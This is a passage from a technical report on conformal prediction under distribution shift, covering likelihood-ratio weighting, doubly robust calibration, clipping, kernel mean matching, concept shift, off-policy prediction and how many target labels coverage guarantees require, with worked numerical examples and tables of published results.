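The last factor is w(x), and the one before it is a constant, which the weighted procedure ignores. We can therefore use the classifier's odds p/(1 − p) as the ratio, where p is its estimated probability that x came from the target. With 100 source inputs and 1,000 target inputs in the two-task example, task A has 80 source and 200 target inputs, so its odds are 2.5. Task B has 20 source and 800 target inputs, so its odds are 40. Both are ten times the true ratios of 0.25 and 4, so the weights are correct.

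Odds become unstable when p is close to 1. Tibshirani and colleagues tried logistic regression and a random forest in their airfoil experiment. The random forest gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which makes the ratio infinite, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Its intervals still varied more in length than those from logistic regression, and some were much longer. Logistic regression had an advantage because it assumes that the log odds are linear in the inputs, and an exponential tilt makes this exactly true.

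How much coverage does a wrong ratio cost? Scale the estimate ŵ so that, like w, it averages 1 over the source, and suppose it comes from data other than the calibration set. Lei and Candès prove that coverage is then at least

1 − α − ½ × E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|,

where E_P is the average over the source. The reason is fairly simple. Weights based on ŵ are exactly right for some target distribution, namely the one whose true ratio is ŵ. The last term is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that this distribution and the real target give to any event, including the event that the set contains the label.

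Suppose a poor classifier estimates the ratios in the two-task example as 0.375 for A and 3.5 for B, which would be correct for a target with 30% A cases and 70% B cases. The average absolute error is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the guarantee drops by 10 points, from 90% to 80%. The actual loss is much smaller. With a very large calibration set, these weights give a threshold of about 8.6, which covers 88.6% of the true target. Pournaderi explains the gap by proving that only errors in w that are related to the scores reduce coverage. Misestimating how common some kind of input is does no harm if the model's errors on those inputs are typical. But computing either the bound or the actual loss requires knowing w.

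Lei and Candès got encouraging results in simulations with a fairly mild shift. They used 1,000 cases and 10 or 100 input variables, estimated e(x) with a standard machine-learning method, and got almost exactly 95% coverage in all eight settings. But e(x) was always between 0.25 and 0.5, so no patient's ratio was more than twice another's. Pournaderi set a harder requirement, that coverage hold for 95% of calibration samples, and got mixed results. With five input variables, logistic regression was accurate enough when its form matched the true shift, but a more flexible kernel estimate was not, mainly because it overestimated the largest ratios.

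### Doubly robust calibration

A good model of the scores can make up for a bad estimate of w. Lei and Candès show this for a score based on quantiles. For 90% coverage, a model estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles of the label at each input. The score measures how far the label falls outside that range, and is negative inside it. If the estimated quantiles are correct, 90% of scores are at or below zero at every input. Reweighting the inputs can't change that, so the threshold is close to zero whatever the weights are. If ŵ is correct, the usual argument for coverage applies even when the quantiles are wrong. In large samples, coverage is therefore right if either estimate is good. Statisticians call this double robustness.

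Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, extend the property to any score. They estimate both ŵ(x) and m̂(t, x), the probability that the score at input x is at most t. They then estimate the target coverage of a threshold t as the sum of two averages:

- the average of m̂(t, x) over the unlabelled target inputs;
- the average of ŵ(x) × (I − m̂(t, x)) over the labelled source cases, where I is 1 if the case's score is at most t and 0 otherwise.

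The threshold is the smallest t for which the sum reaches 1 − α. If m̂ is right, the first average is correct and the second is close to zero for any weights, since I equals m̂ on average. If ŵ is right, the second average measures how wrong m̂ is on the target and cancels the error in the first.

When both estimates are wrong, the combined formula's error depends on the product of their errors. In the two-task example, the correct threshold for a very large calibration set is 8.75, which covers 87.5% of B cases and 90% of the target. Suppose the ratios are the poor estimates of 0.375 and 3.5, and m̂ is right about task A but puts B coverage at 92.5%, which is 5 points too high. Weighting alone then estimates the threshold's target coverage at 91.25%, and the score model alone estimates it at 94%. The combined formula gives 94% minus 0.2 × 3.5 × 5 points, or 90.5%, which is closer to the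 true 90% than either.

Yang and colleagues prove that the error in this estimate is never larger than a product of the two estimation errors. By their account, the error in Lei and Candès's method is comparable to the smaller of the two. A product of two small numbers is much smaller than either, so coverage can get close to its target even with learning algorithms whose errors shrink fairly slowly as data grows. But this result applies only to large samples. For a given number of cases, the method does not guarantee 90% coverage, and a team can't easily tell how far below 90% it might be.

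### Why the exact guarantee is out of reach

Better methods can't remove this limitation without further assumptions. Yang and colleagues consider methods that are given neither w nor the distribution of labels given inputs. They prove that if such a method guarantees target coverage of at least 1 − α in finite samples, for every covariate shift with continuous data, then its prediction set contains almost any given label with probability at least 1 − α. If labels can be any real number, its intervals have infinite expected length, however many source labels and target inputs it uses.

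The proof turns the prediction set into a statistical test. Suppose a method had the guarantee, and we could look up the true label of one target case. We could then test whether a shift is a covariate shift by raising an alarm if the label is outside the set. The probability of a false alarm would be at most α under every covariate shift.

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that, with continuous inputs, any test that limits false alarms to α under every covariate shift also detects other kinds of shift with probability at most α, which makes it useless. No exact input recurs, so a finite sample cannot distinguish a real difference between source and target labels from one that comes from very fine differences in the inputs.

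If we replace every target label with a value very close to an arbitrary number y, the shift is no longer a covariate shift. The alarm probability is still at most α, though, so the set must contain the new label with probability at least 1 − α. The method never sees target labels, so the replacement doesn't change its sets. The original sets must therefore contain values near y with probability at least 1 − α. Since y was arbitrary, the sets must be uselessly large.

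A team can have an informative guarantee if it knows the likelihood ratio w, or if it makes assumptions about w or the labels. Otherwise it gets only approximate coverage in large samples. The remedies for extreme or high-dimensional ratios all make assumptions about w or the labels.

### Clipping extreme ratios

One remedy is to cap the ratio w(x) at some level B. Tibshirani and colleagues did something similar after fitting their random forest. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) instead builds the cap into the fitting and corrects for the error the cap introduces.

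The estimate ŵ of the likelihood ratio w is the function, with no value above B, that minimises half the source average of ŵ² minus the target average of ŵ. Both averages need only unlabelled inputs. The target average of ŵ equals the source average of w × ŵ, so this quantity is half the average squared difference between ŵ and w over the source, minus a constant. Minimising it brings ŵ as close to w as the cap allows, without requiring anyone to observe w.

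Clipping the ratio at B removes Δ = E_P[max(w(X) − B, 0)] of the target distribution's probability, and coverage can fall by as much as Δ. The true ratio averages 1 over the source, so Δ equals 1 minus the clipped ratio's average and can be estimated. Wang and Goel then run the weighted procedure with the coverage target raised by the estimated Δ plus 5ε, where ε is an allowance for estimation error.

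Their main theorem assumes that the true ratio belongs to the family of functions the learner can fit, that this family isn't too complex, and that the scores have a continuous distribution. Coverage is then between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2Δ + 12ε with high probability over the samples. The required sample sizes depend on B but not on how extreme the true ratios are. If the family doesn't contain the true ratio, some loss of coverage remains, and the method can't estimate it.

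Clipping helps most when a few ratios are enormous. Wang and Goel give the example of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 with w(x) = 1/(2√x). The chi-squared divergence is infinite, but Δ is only 1/(4B), or 2.5 points for a cap of B = 10. Ignoring the shift could lower coverage by up to 25 points.

Clipping adds coverage and therefore widens the sets. The theorem requires a number of unlabelled source inputs that grows like B⁴/ε⁴, which is 10¹² before constants when B = 10 and ε = 0.01. It therefore supports clipping in principle but is less useful as a guide to how many cases a team needs.

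Wang and Goel also tested clipping on iWildCam, about 203,000 wildlife photographs of 182 species. In each of 30 trials, they calibrated on 20 camera locations and tested on 20 others, aiming for 80% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short. Standard weighting and clipping both averaged about 80%, and clipping varied less between trials. However, setting the cap B to 40 or 80 led to significant under-coverage.

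The best cap depends on the amount of data. In Pournaderi's subgroup example, where w is known, a cap of 1 lowers the largest ratio from 21 to about 1 and reduces coverage by one percentage point. The cap that minimises the total margin for the weighted threshold is 5 with 2,000 calibration cases and 10 with 5,000. With 20,000, the margin is smallest without clipping.

### Matching the inputs and declining the rest

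When inputs have many dimensions, estimating w at every point is hard. It is also unnecessary, since the procedure only uses w to make the calibration inputs resemble the target inputs. Kernel mean matching looks for weights that do this directly. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) applies it to conformal prediction. Each calibration case gets a weight between 0 and a cap, and the weights average close to 1. They are chosen so that each function in a large family of smooth functions has nearly the same average over the weighted calibration inputs as over the target inputs. The mismatch is the largest remaining difference between these averages, over functions of a fixed size.

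Their coverage theorem assumes that the probability of a score below any given threshold varies smoothly with the input, so that a function in the family can approximate it. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage then differs from 1 − α by no more than a multiple of the mismatch, plus an approximation error, plus

(5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √n_eff.

The theorem shows a tradeoff in choosing the weights, since more extreme weights can reduce the mismatch but also reduce the effective sample size. Its numerical guarantee is weak. For δ = 0.05 and an effective sample size of 31, the last term alone is 1.1, so the bound is no restriction, because a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway. Reducing that term to 5 percentage points requires an effective sample size of about 15,500.

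No weights can match target inputs that have nothing similar in the source. Laghuvarapu and colleagues therefore add a selective version. The user sets the minimum share of target inputs to keep, and the algorithm drops those that are hardest to match, then recomputes the weights for the rest. On benchmarks for predicting molecular properties, the gap between actual and intended coverage was less than half that of existing methods. However, the coverage result applies only to the inputs the method keeps, so a drug developer would get no interval for the most unusual molecules, which may be the ones of most interest.

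### Weighting by known groups

The problem is much easier if the shift only changes the mix of known groups. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a study that samples pupils at random within each school but reaches some schools more than others. They assume that inputs and labels within each group have the same distribution in source and target, so the likelihood ratio is the same for everyone in a group. They also assume that the target share q_k of each group k is known, for instance from plentiful unlabelled data, so only the source shares need estimating.

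The method gives each calibration case in group k the weight q_k/n_k, where n_k is the number of calibration cases in that group. The threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the weighted scores. The method places weight at infinity only if a group is missing from the calibration set. In the two-task example, each A case has a weight of 0.2/80 = 0.25% and each B case 0.8/20 = 4%. All the A cases and 18 of the B cases together contribute 20% + 72% = 92%, so the threshold is 9.0 for both tasks. Standard weighting gave a threshold of 9.5 for task B because it also placed the new case's weight at infinity.

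The general bound of Lei and Candès is loose here. With K groups of equal size, it allows coverage to fall by order √(K/n), because each group's source share is uncertain. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove far tighter bounds, and the weights suggest why this is possible. The n_k cases in group k have a total weight of exactly q_k, so if the sample happens to include too many pupils from one school, each of them counts for less and the mix of schools stays correct.

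The guaranteed coverage is still slightly below 1 − α, and putting the new case's weight back at infinity doesn't fix this. A larger risk is that the groups are too coarse. If the target contains more B cases and also longer prompts within task B, the likelihood ratio varies within that group. Splitting task B by prompt length would help, but it would leave fewer calibration cases in each group, and a group with none has all its weight at infinity. If such groups make up more than α of the target, every interval is infinite.

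## Why does weighting fail when the relation between inputs and labels changes?

Weighting assumes that each input has the same distribution of labels in the source and the target. Suppose the people who rate task B change their standards at the same time as task B becomes more common. The new standards don't change the likelihood ratio of the inputs, so even if a team knows that ratio perfectly, the weighted intervals can fall far short of 90% coverage.

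### The factor that no longer cancels

The proof of weighted coverage needs the likelihood ratio between target and source for a whole case, input and label together. That ratio is

w(x, y) = Q(x)Q(y|x) / (P(x)P(y|x)) = w(x) × r(x, y), where r(x, y) = Q(y|x)/P(y|x).

Under covariate shift r is 1, but under concept shift it survives. It is above 1 for labels that have become more common for their input and below 1 for labels that have become rarer. The rest of the proof still works with w(x, y) in place of w(x). Given the n calibration cases and the new one, in no particular order, the probability that case j is the new one becomes

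w(x_j)r(x_j, y_j) / (w(x_1)r(x_1, y_1) + … + w(x_{n+1})r(x_{n+1}, y_{n+1})).

The weighted procedure leaves out r, so it gives the scores the wrong probabilities. No function of the inputs alone can replace r. At any one input, r averages 1 over the source labels, so if it were the same for every label, it would equal 1. If the distribution of labels at that input changes, r must therefore depend on y. A better estimate of w(x) doesn't help either, because the classifier that estimates it uses only the inputs.

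### How much coverage is lost

With a very large calibration set, the weight of the new case becomes negligible and the threshold settles at a fixed number t. Write F_P(t|x) for the probability that a source case with input x has a score of at most t, and F_Q(t|x) for the same probability in the target. Weighting makes the calibration inputs resemble the target inputs, but the scores still come from source labels. So t is the number for which

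the average of F_P(t|x) over target inputs = 1 − α.

The actual coverage is the average of F_Q(t|x) over the same inputs. Subtracting one from the other gives the coverage gap:

(1 − α) − coverage = the average over target inputs of F_P(t|x) − F_Q(t|x).

In the two-task example, suppose the errors on task B double in the target, so that they spread evenly up to 20 points instead of 10. Task A and the mix of tasks stay the same, so the ratios of 0.25 and 4 are still correct, and the 100 calibration cases still give thresholds of 9.0 for A and 9.5 for B. All A cases are within their threshold, but only 9.5/20 = 47.5% of B cases are. Coverage of the target falls from 96% to 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 47.5% = 58%.

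Collecting more calibration cases from the source makes this slightly worse, because it removes the accidental coverage above 90%. The large-sample threshold is 8.75, and the table shows its coverage after different changes to task B.

| Errors on task B in the target | Coverage of B | Coverage of the target | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.5% | 90% | 0 |
| Twice as large | 43.75% | 55% | 35 points |
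| Half as large | 100% | 100% | −10 points |
| Same size, opposite direction | 87.5% | 90% | 0 |

The last row shows a concept shift that does not affect coverage. If the model used to rate B responses too high and now rates them too low by the same amounts, the scores stay the same even though the labels have changed, because the scores are absolute errors. Concept shift affects coverage only when it changes the distribution of the scores.

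Coverage can be lower or higher than the target, and nobody can tell which beforehand without further assumptions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give the example of labels whose spread around the prediction changes over time. The intervals cover too little if the spread grows and too much if it shrinks.

If the distribution of inputs doesn't change, w(x) is 1 everywhere and the weighted procedure is the same as the ordinary one. Suppose the target keeps the source's mix of 80% A and 20% B, and the only change is that the errors on B double. With or without weighting, the large-sample threshold is 5, which covers all of A and 25% of B, or 85% of the target. A team that checked for covariate shift would correctly find none.

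### A bound from total variation

The total variation distance between two distributions, written d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values.

The argument behind Lei and Candès's bound for estimated ratios works here too. Weights based on w(x) are exactly right for an imaginary target with the new inputs and the old labelling, and coverage on the real target can be lower by at most the distance between the two:

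coverage ≥ 1 − α − the average over target inputs of d_TV(P(Y|x), Q(Y|x)).

In the example, the distance is 0 for task A and 0.5 for task B, because half of task B's doubled errors exceed 10 and no source error does. The average distance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The bound therefore guarantees at least 50% coverage, while actual coverage is 55% in large samples and 58% with the 100 calibration cases.

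Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound, which makes no assumption about how the cases are distributed or whether they depend on each other. It applies to weights that somebody fixes in advance, for example by trusting recent cases more than old ones. Let S be the list of the n + 1 scores, including the new case's real score, and let S^i be the same list after the new score and the i-th calibration score trade places. If p_i is the share of the total weight on calibration case i, then

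coverage ≥ 1 − α − (p_1 × d_TV(S, S^1) + … + p_n × d_TV(S, S^n)).

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged and the loss is zero. Otherwise, each calibration case adds to the loss in proportion to its weight and to how much the distribution of its score differs from that of the new case's score. The version in Angelopoulos and colleagues also requires the new case to have at least as much weight as any calibration case.

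Likelihood-ratio weights aren't fixed in advance, since they depend on the inputs. In the two-task example, though, they depend only on the tasks, so we can treat the tasks as given and check the bound for a new B case. The calibration set's B cases have 80/104 = 76.9% of the weight and its A cases have 19.2%. Trading a new B score for an old B score is noticeable only when the new one exceeds 10, so that distance is 0.5. Trading it for an A score goes unnoticed only when the new one is at most 2, which happens 10% of the time, so that distance is 0.9. The loss is at most 0.769 × 0.5 + 0.192 × 0.9, or 56 points. The bound guarantees at least 34% coverage for B cases, and they actually get 47.5%. (A new A case has less weight than the calibration B cases, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.)

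This bound is looser partly because it also includes a penalty for the A cases, which differ from a B case even without concept shift. This difference alone would give a penalty of 15 points, although the likelihood-ratio weights handle it correctly. The doubling of the errors adds the other 40 points.

Both calculations used the fact that errors on B had doubled, which a developer could learn only from target labels. If the errors had halved instead, the calibration set, target inputs, weights and intervals would all have been the same, so a developer couldn't have used them to tell the two situations apart. The bounds explain how coverage degrades, but a team without target labels can't use them to calculate a number to report.

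For weights that depend on the data, Barber and colleagues suggest conditioning the distances on the weights, but leave the details open. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) adds that these conditional distances can't be computed from a single stream of data. A stream has only one observation at each moment, which isn't enough to determine a distribution.

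Fixed weights are still useful if labels keep arriving after the change. Suppose each case counts 1% less than the one after it. If the relation changed k cases ago and has been stable since, Barber and colleagues show that the loss of coverage is at most 0.99^k. This bound guarantees nothing just after the change, but after 300 new labelled cases it limits the loss to about 5 percentage points.

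One of their simulations has concept shift without covariate shift. The inputs of all 2,000 cases came from the same distribution, but the coefficients linking inputs to labels changed abruptly after case 500 and again after case 1,500. The likelihood ratio of the inputs is 1 throughout, so weighting by it would have changed nothing. At each step, the methods used all earlier labels to predict the next one, with a target coverage of 90%.

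| Method | Average coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 83.5% | 5.99 |
| Scores weighted towards recent cases | 88.4% | 6.83 |
| Scores and regression both weighted towards recent cases | 90.6% | 4.13 |

The ordinary method's coverage drops steeply just after each change, which the averages don't show. The third method does best because its model also relearns the relation and so makes smaller errors. These results depend on fresh labels. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the old data.

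### When somebody knows the full ratio

Weighting by w(x) fails under concept shift, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting by the full ratio w(x, y) keeps the guarantee. In the row of the table where the errors on B halve, the full ratio is 4 × 2 = 8 for B cases with errors up to 5 and 0 for B cases with larger errors. Using these weights lowers the large-sample threshold from 8.75 to 4.375 and returns coverage to 90%.

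The overlap condition now applies to labels as well as inputs. When the errors double, a B label more than 10 points from the prediction never occurs in the source, so its ratio is infinite. Even if we knew the shift exactly, the procedure would have to include every label between 10 and 20 points away.

The computation also gets harder, as *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) explains. The new case's weight, w(x, y), now depends on the candidate label y, so the threshold does too, and the procedure has to test the candidates one at a time.

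Where would anyone get the full ratio? The best-developed case is off-policy prediction. A system observes an input x, chooses an action a according to a policy, and receives an outcome y. Its developers have records from an old policy and want to predict the outcomes of a new one before they deploy it. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, treat this as a concept shift. The inputs have the same distribution under both policies, but the outcomes for a given input change because the system acts differently. The ratio is

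w(x, y) = (sum over actions of P(y|x, a) × new policy's probability of a) / (the same sum with the old policy's probabilities).

For example, suppose that for some user, website 1 is relevant 90% of the time and website 2 only 30% of the time. The old policy recommends website 1 with probability 80%, and the new one with probability 20%. The share of relevant recommendations falls from 78% to 42%, so the ratio of new to old is 0.54. The share of irrelevant ones rises from 22% to 58%, a ratio of 2.6. An irrelevant recommendation in the calibration data should therefore count almost five times as much as a relevant one.

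The developers can compute this without any outcomes from the new policy because they chose that policy and assume that P(y|x, a), the effect of each action, stays the same. They still have to estimate P(y|x, a), and often the old policy, from the records. If the action were treated as part of the input, the same problem would be a covariate shift, which is how Lei and Candès frame their treatment example.

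Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with four actions and 5,000 calibration cases. As the new policy moved further from the old one, the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell from 90% to 87% and then to 85%. With estimated joint ratios, coverage stayed between 90% and 91%, and the intervals became up to about 10% longer. On a Microsoft dataset of website recommendations, ordinary coverage rose instead, reaching 96% under the largest change of policy. With the joint ratios, it stayed between 89% and 91%.

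An estimate of P(y|x, a) can also give an interval for outcomes under the new policy without conformal prediction. When Taufiq and colleagues tested such intervals, coverage fell to 87% in the simulation. They attribute this to errors in the estimate, which affect these intervals directly but affect conformal intervals only through the ratio. They also extend Lei and Candès's bound for estimated ratios to this setting. Both bounds concern coverage averaged over possible calibration sets. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, instead develop intervals that, with high probability, reach their coverage on the particular dataset a team has.

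Kuipers and colleagues predict the paths of several interacting agents, such as racing cars, when some of the agents switch from one known policy to another. They avoid estimating the effects of actions by predicting the switching agents' actions along with the paths. The unknown laws of motion then appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancel, leaving only the policies. Because testing every possible path is impractical, they use the largest ratio found in the region for all the paths, which can only make the region bigger. In their experiments, coverage stayed close to its target for outputs of up to 72 dimensions, in settings where the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell by up to 20%.

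*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the weighting principle to data with any kind of shift or dependence. If f is the joint density of all n + 1 cases, the weight of case j is the sum of f over the orderings that put j last, divided by the sum of f over all orderings. With these weights, coverage is at least 1 − α. The paper acknowledges that the theorem is hard to apply in practice, because it requires knowing f and the number of orderings grows factorially. The algorithms that the paper runs are for systems that choose their own next inputs, as in protein design, and they assume that P(Y|X) does not change.

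So the theorem applies to concept shift only if we already know how the labels changed. For a reward model, we would need to know how the new ratings are distributed for each response, which is what the reward interval is supposed to predict. Off-policy prediction avoids this circularity because the developers caused the change and know its form.

### A real shift during the COVID-19 pandemic

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) measured how far the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction can fall on real data. The data are business records from a supply chain, with eight tasks such as predicting an order's payment terms. For each task, Lee used LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, to train 50 classifiers on records from before February 2020. Lee calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020, ran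 a first check on the other half, and ran the final test on records from after July 2020. The last column below gives the drop in coverage in a placebo version of the study, which used 2018 records for training and 2019 records for calibration and testing.

| Task | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Drop (points) | Placebo drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 0.0 |
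| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Delivery terms (per item) | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms (per order) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The promised rate was 90%, and the calibration sets had at least 35,000 cases, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the drops.

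The study doesn't isolate concept shift, however. The inputs changed in every task, with at least half of the features differing significantly between training and test. Some features had no overlap, since new products and customers had entered the records. For two of the three worst tasks, the classifiers relied most on a document number, and only about 2% of its values occurred in both periods. Lee rates two of the three worst tasks as mainly covariate shift, but bases the ratings on changes in label frequencies and accuracy, neither of which measures P(Y|X) directly. The study also tested only unweighted prediction sets, so it doesn't show how far weighting would have reduced the loss. Where features don't overlap, weighting could have produced only uninformative sets.

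The choice of score may have caused part of the collapse. Lee's score adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one, so a correct prediction made with 98% confidence has a score of 0.98. If the threshold is below 0.98, the prediction set leaves out the correct class, unless the software always keeps the top class. On shipping conditions, the classifiers became more confident and their accuracy rose by 11.9 points, while coverage fell by 71.6 points.

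Coverage loss on the same records varied widely between models. CatBoost, another program based on decision trees, lost only 1.1 points of coverage on shipping conditions, but 61.8 on shipping point, where LightGBM lost 18.5. Any change in P(Y|X) was the same for both models. As in the formula for the coverage gap, the loss depends on how a shift changes a particular model's scores. This may also be why standard tests for a change in the inputs detected one on all eight tasks, yet their readings were almost unrelated to how much coverage each task lost.

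## Can unlabelled data reveal or repair a changed relation, and how many labels would it take?

A company can usually log millions of unlabelled prompts and responses from the target cheaply, but rating them carefully takes time and money. Under covariate shift, these unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the likelihood ratio. But no number of them can show how the labels have changed unless the team assumes in advance what kind of shift has happened.

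### Different targets behind the same data

Statisticians call a quantity unidentified when two possible worlds produce the same observable data but give the quantity different values. Coverage in the two-task example is unidentified, because the errors on task B may have doubled or halved. Bigger samples don't help, because even a team that knew the source distribution P(X, Y) and the target input distribution Q(X) perfectly couldn't tell whether coverage of the target was 55% or 100%.

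Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy is identified only if P(X, Y), Q(X) and the assumed kind of shift together leave a single possible Q(Y|X). Estimating that accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

Covariate shift and label shift both satisfy this condition, but they can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In the earlier flu example, 80% of people with flu and 10% of everyone else have a cough. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, then 13.5% of its patients have a cough, and a classifier that diagnoses flu whenever a patient coughs is 89.5% accurate. Suppose the share of patients with a cough later rises to 31%.

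- Under label shift, flu causes coughs as often as before, so the new share of flu patients, q, satisfies 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.31. This gives q = 30%. The classifier is right about 80% of flu patients and 90% of the others, or 87% overall.
- Under covariate shift, a coughing patient has flu with the same probability as before, about 30%. The classifier is now wrong about most of a much larger group, and its accuracy falls to 77%.

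Counting more coughs can't show which figure is right, but testing some patients for flu could. If neither assumption holds, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about hypothesis tests. A change in the inputs proves a change in the label frequencies if P(X|Y) is fixed, but not in general.

Label-free estimates can still work well in practice. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on the source. They then estimate the target error rate as the share of target inputs below that threshold. On image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, the method uses no target labels, so its estimate stays the same if the labels change and the inputs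 don't. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail on some shifts.

### The cost of covering every possible relation

A label-free method can always guarantee coverage by returning every possible label. Without restrictions on how the labels may have changed, it can do only slightly better. The following derivation is original to this report.

Suppose there are K possible labels. Let π_k(x) be the probability that the method's set for input x contains label k, taking into account the random draw of its data and any randomness in the method itself. The method never sees a target label, so these probabilities are the same for every Q(Y|X). Now let the true label at each input be the one that the method includes least often. Coverage is then the target average of the smallest π_k(x), and the guarantee requires this average to be at least 1 − α. The expected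 size of the set at x is π_1(x) + … + π_K(x), which is at least K times the smallest of these terms. Therefore

expected set size ≥ K × (target average of the smallest π_k(x)) ≥ K(1 − α).

No method can improve on this bound, and a trivial method achieves it by returning all K labels with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise. With ratings from 1 to 5 and a 90% guarantee, the sets must contain at least 4.5 ratings on average. Knowing the likelihood ratio doesn't lower this bound, although it does avoid the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues, which applies to unknown covariate shifts.

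The bound applies to guarantees that hold for every possible relation. A method that returns a single rating might still be right 90% of the time on the shift that occurs, but guaranteeing this in advance would require further assumptions.

### Coverage for every class

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies the stricter goal of covering each class at the chosen rate, so that high coverage on common classes can't offset low coverage on rare ones. The paper proves that lacking labels puts a method at a disadvantage even if it has to allow for only two possible targets.

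For example, suppose 10% of a set of wildlife photographs show a fox by day, which the model easily recognises. Another 10% are blurred night shots, and the label "fox" has a higher nonconformity score on every one of them than on any daytime fox. In one possible target none of the night shots shows a fox, and in another all of them do. A threshold that covers 90% of the daytime foxes covers 90% of all foxes in the first target but only 45% in the second.

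To cover 90% of foxes in the second target, a method must include "fox" in at least 80% of its sets for night shots, even if it covers every daytime fox. The photographs are the same in both targets, so a method that uses no labels from the target includes "fox" equally often for night shots in the first target, where it is always wrong. This adds 10% × 80% = 0.08 unnecessary labels to the average set. Han and colleagues give the general formula for this increase as m(θ − α)/θ, where m is the share of all inputs in the ambiguous region and θ is the share of the class that lies there in the second target. Here m is 0.1 and θ is 0.5.

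The increase is small because only one label is in doubt, and only on a tenth of the inputs. If the method has to allow for every possible relation, the bound of K(1 − α) applies here too, since covering every class at 90% means covering at least 90% on average.

Han and colleagues say that their result does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift, a bounded likelihood ratio for inputs and labels together, or another assumption that links the source to the target. The result also does not mean that label-free methods fail on every shift.

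They also measured the coverage achieved using only source labels under real shifts, with a target of 90%. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for a single threshold shared by all classes, and the figure after it is for a separate threshold for each class.

| Shift | Classes | Average coverage | Coverage of the weakest class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
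| Human actions, new dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Clip art to real images | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to real images | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

With clip art, average coverage was 98%, but one class had only 19%. Separate thresholds largely fixed this, but they did not help when the sensor changed. With sketches, they raised coverage for the weakest class but lowered average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes from 87% to 78%. On the first shift, Han and colleagues also tried weighting by an estimated likelihood ratio, which raised coverage for many classes but left others well below the target.

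Source calibration can fail badly, as it did on these datasets, and the source thresholds did not indicate when it would. These failures don't prove that P(Y|X) changed, because nobody knows what kind of shift the datasets contain.

### How many target labels are enough

With labelled cases from the target, a team can discard the source calibration set and run the ordinary split procedure. It still needs at least nine labels for a finite threshold at the 90% level, and with nine the threshold is the largest score. Coverage is 90% on average across samples, but it can be much lower for a single sample. It is below 80% if all nine scores fall in the lowest 80% of the score distribution, which has probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

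With more labels, a team can get a guarantee for its particular sample. A threshold set at the largest of m scores covers less than 90% with probability at most 0.9^m, which is below 5% once m reaches 29.

Han and colleagues extend this idea to K classes in what they call a target audit. They want every class to have coverage of at least 1 − α at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Each class therefore gets a small share of the permitted failure probability, δ/(2K). (The factor of 2 reserves half of δ for limiting how far coverage exceeds its target.) A class has a finite threshold only if (1 − α)^m ≤ δ/(2K), where m is its number of labels, so

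m ≥ log(δ/(2K)) / log(1 − α).

For 10 classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the permitted failure probability is 0.0025 per class. The formula gives 56.9, so each class needs 57 labels.

| Goal at the 90% level | Labels per class | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, averaged over samples | – | 9 |
| Average coverage, with 95% confidence | – | 29 |
| Each of 10 classes, with 95% confidence | 57 | 570 |
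| Each of 60 classes, with 95% confidence | 74 | 4,440 |
| Each of 345 classes, with 95% confidence | 91 | 31,395 |

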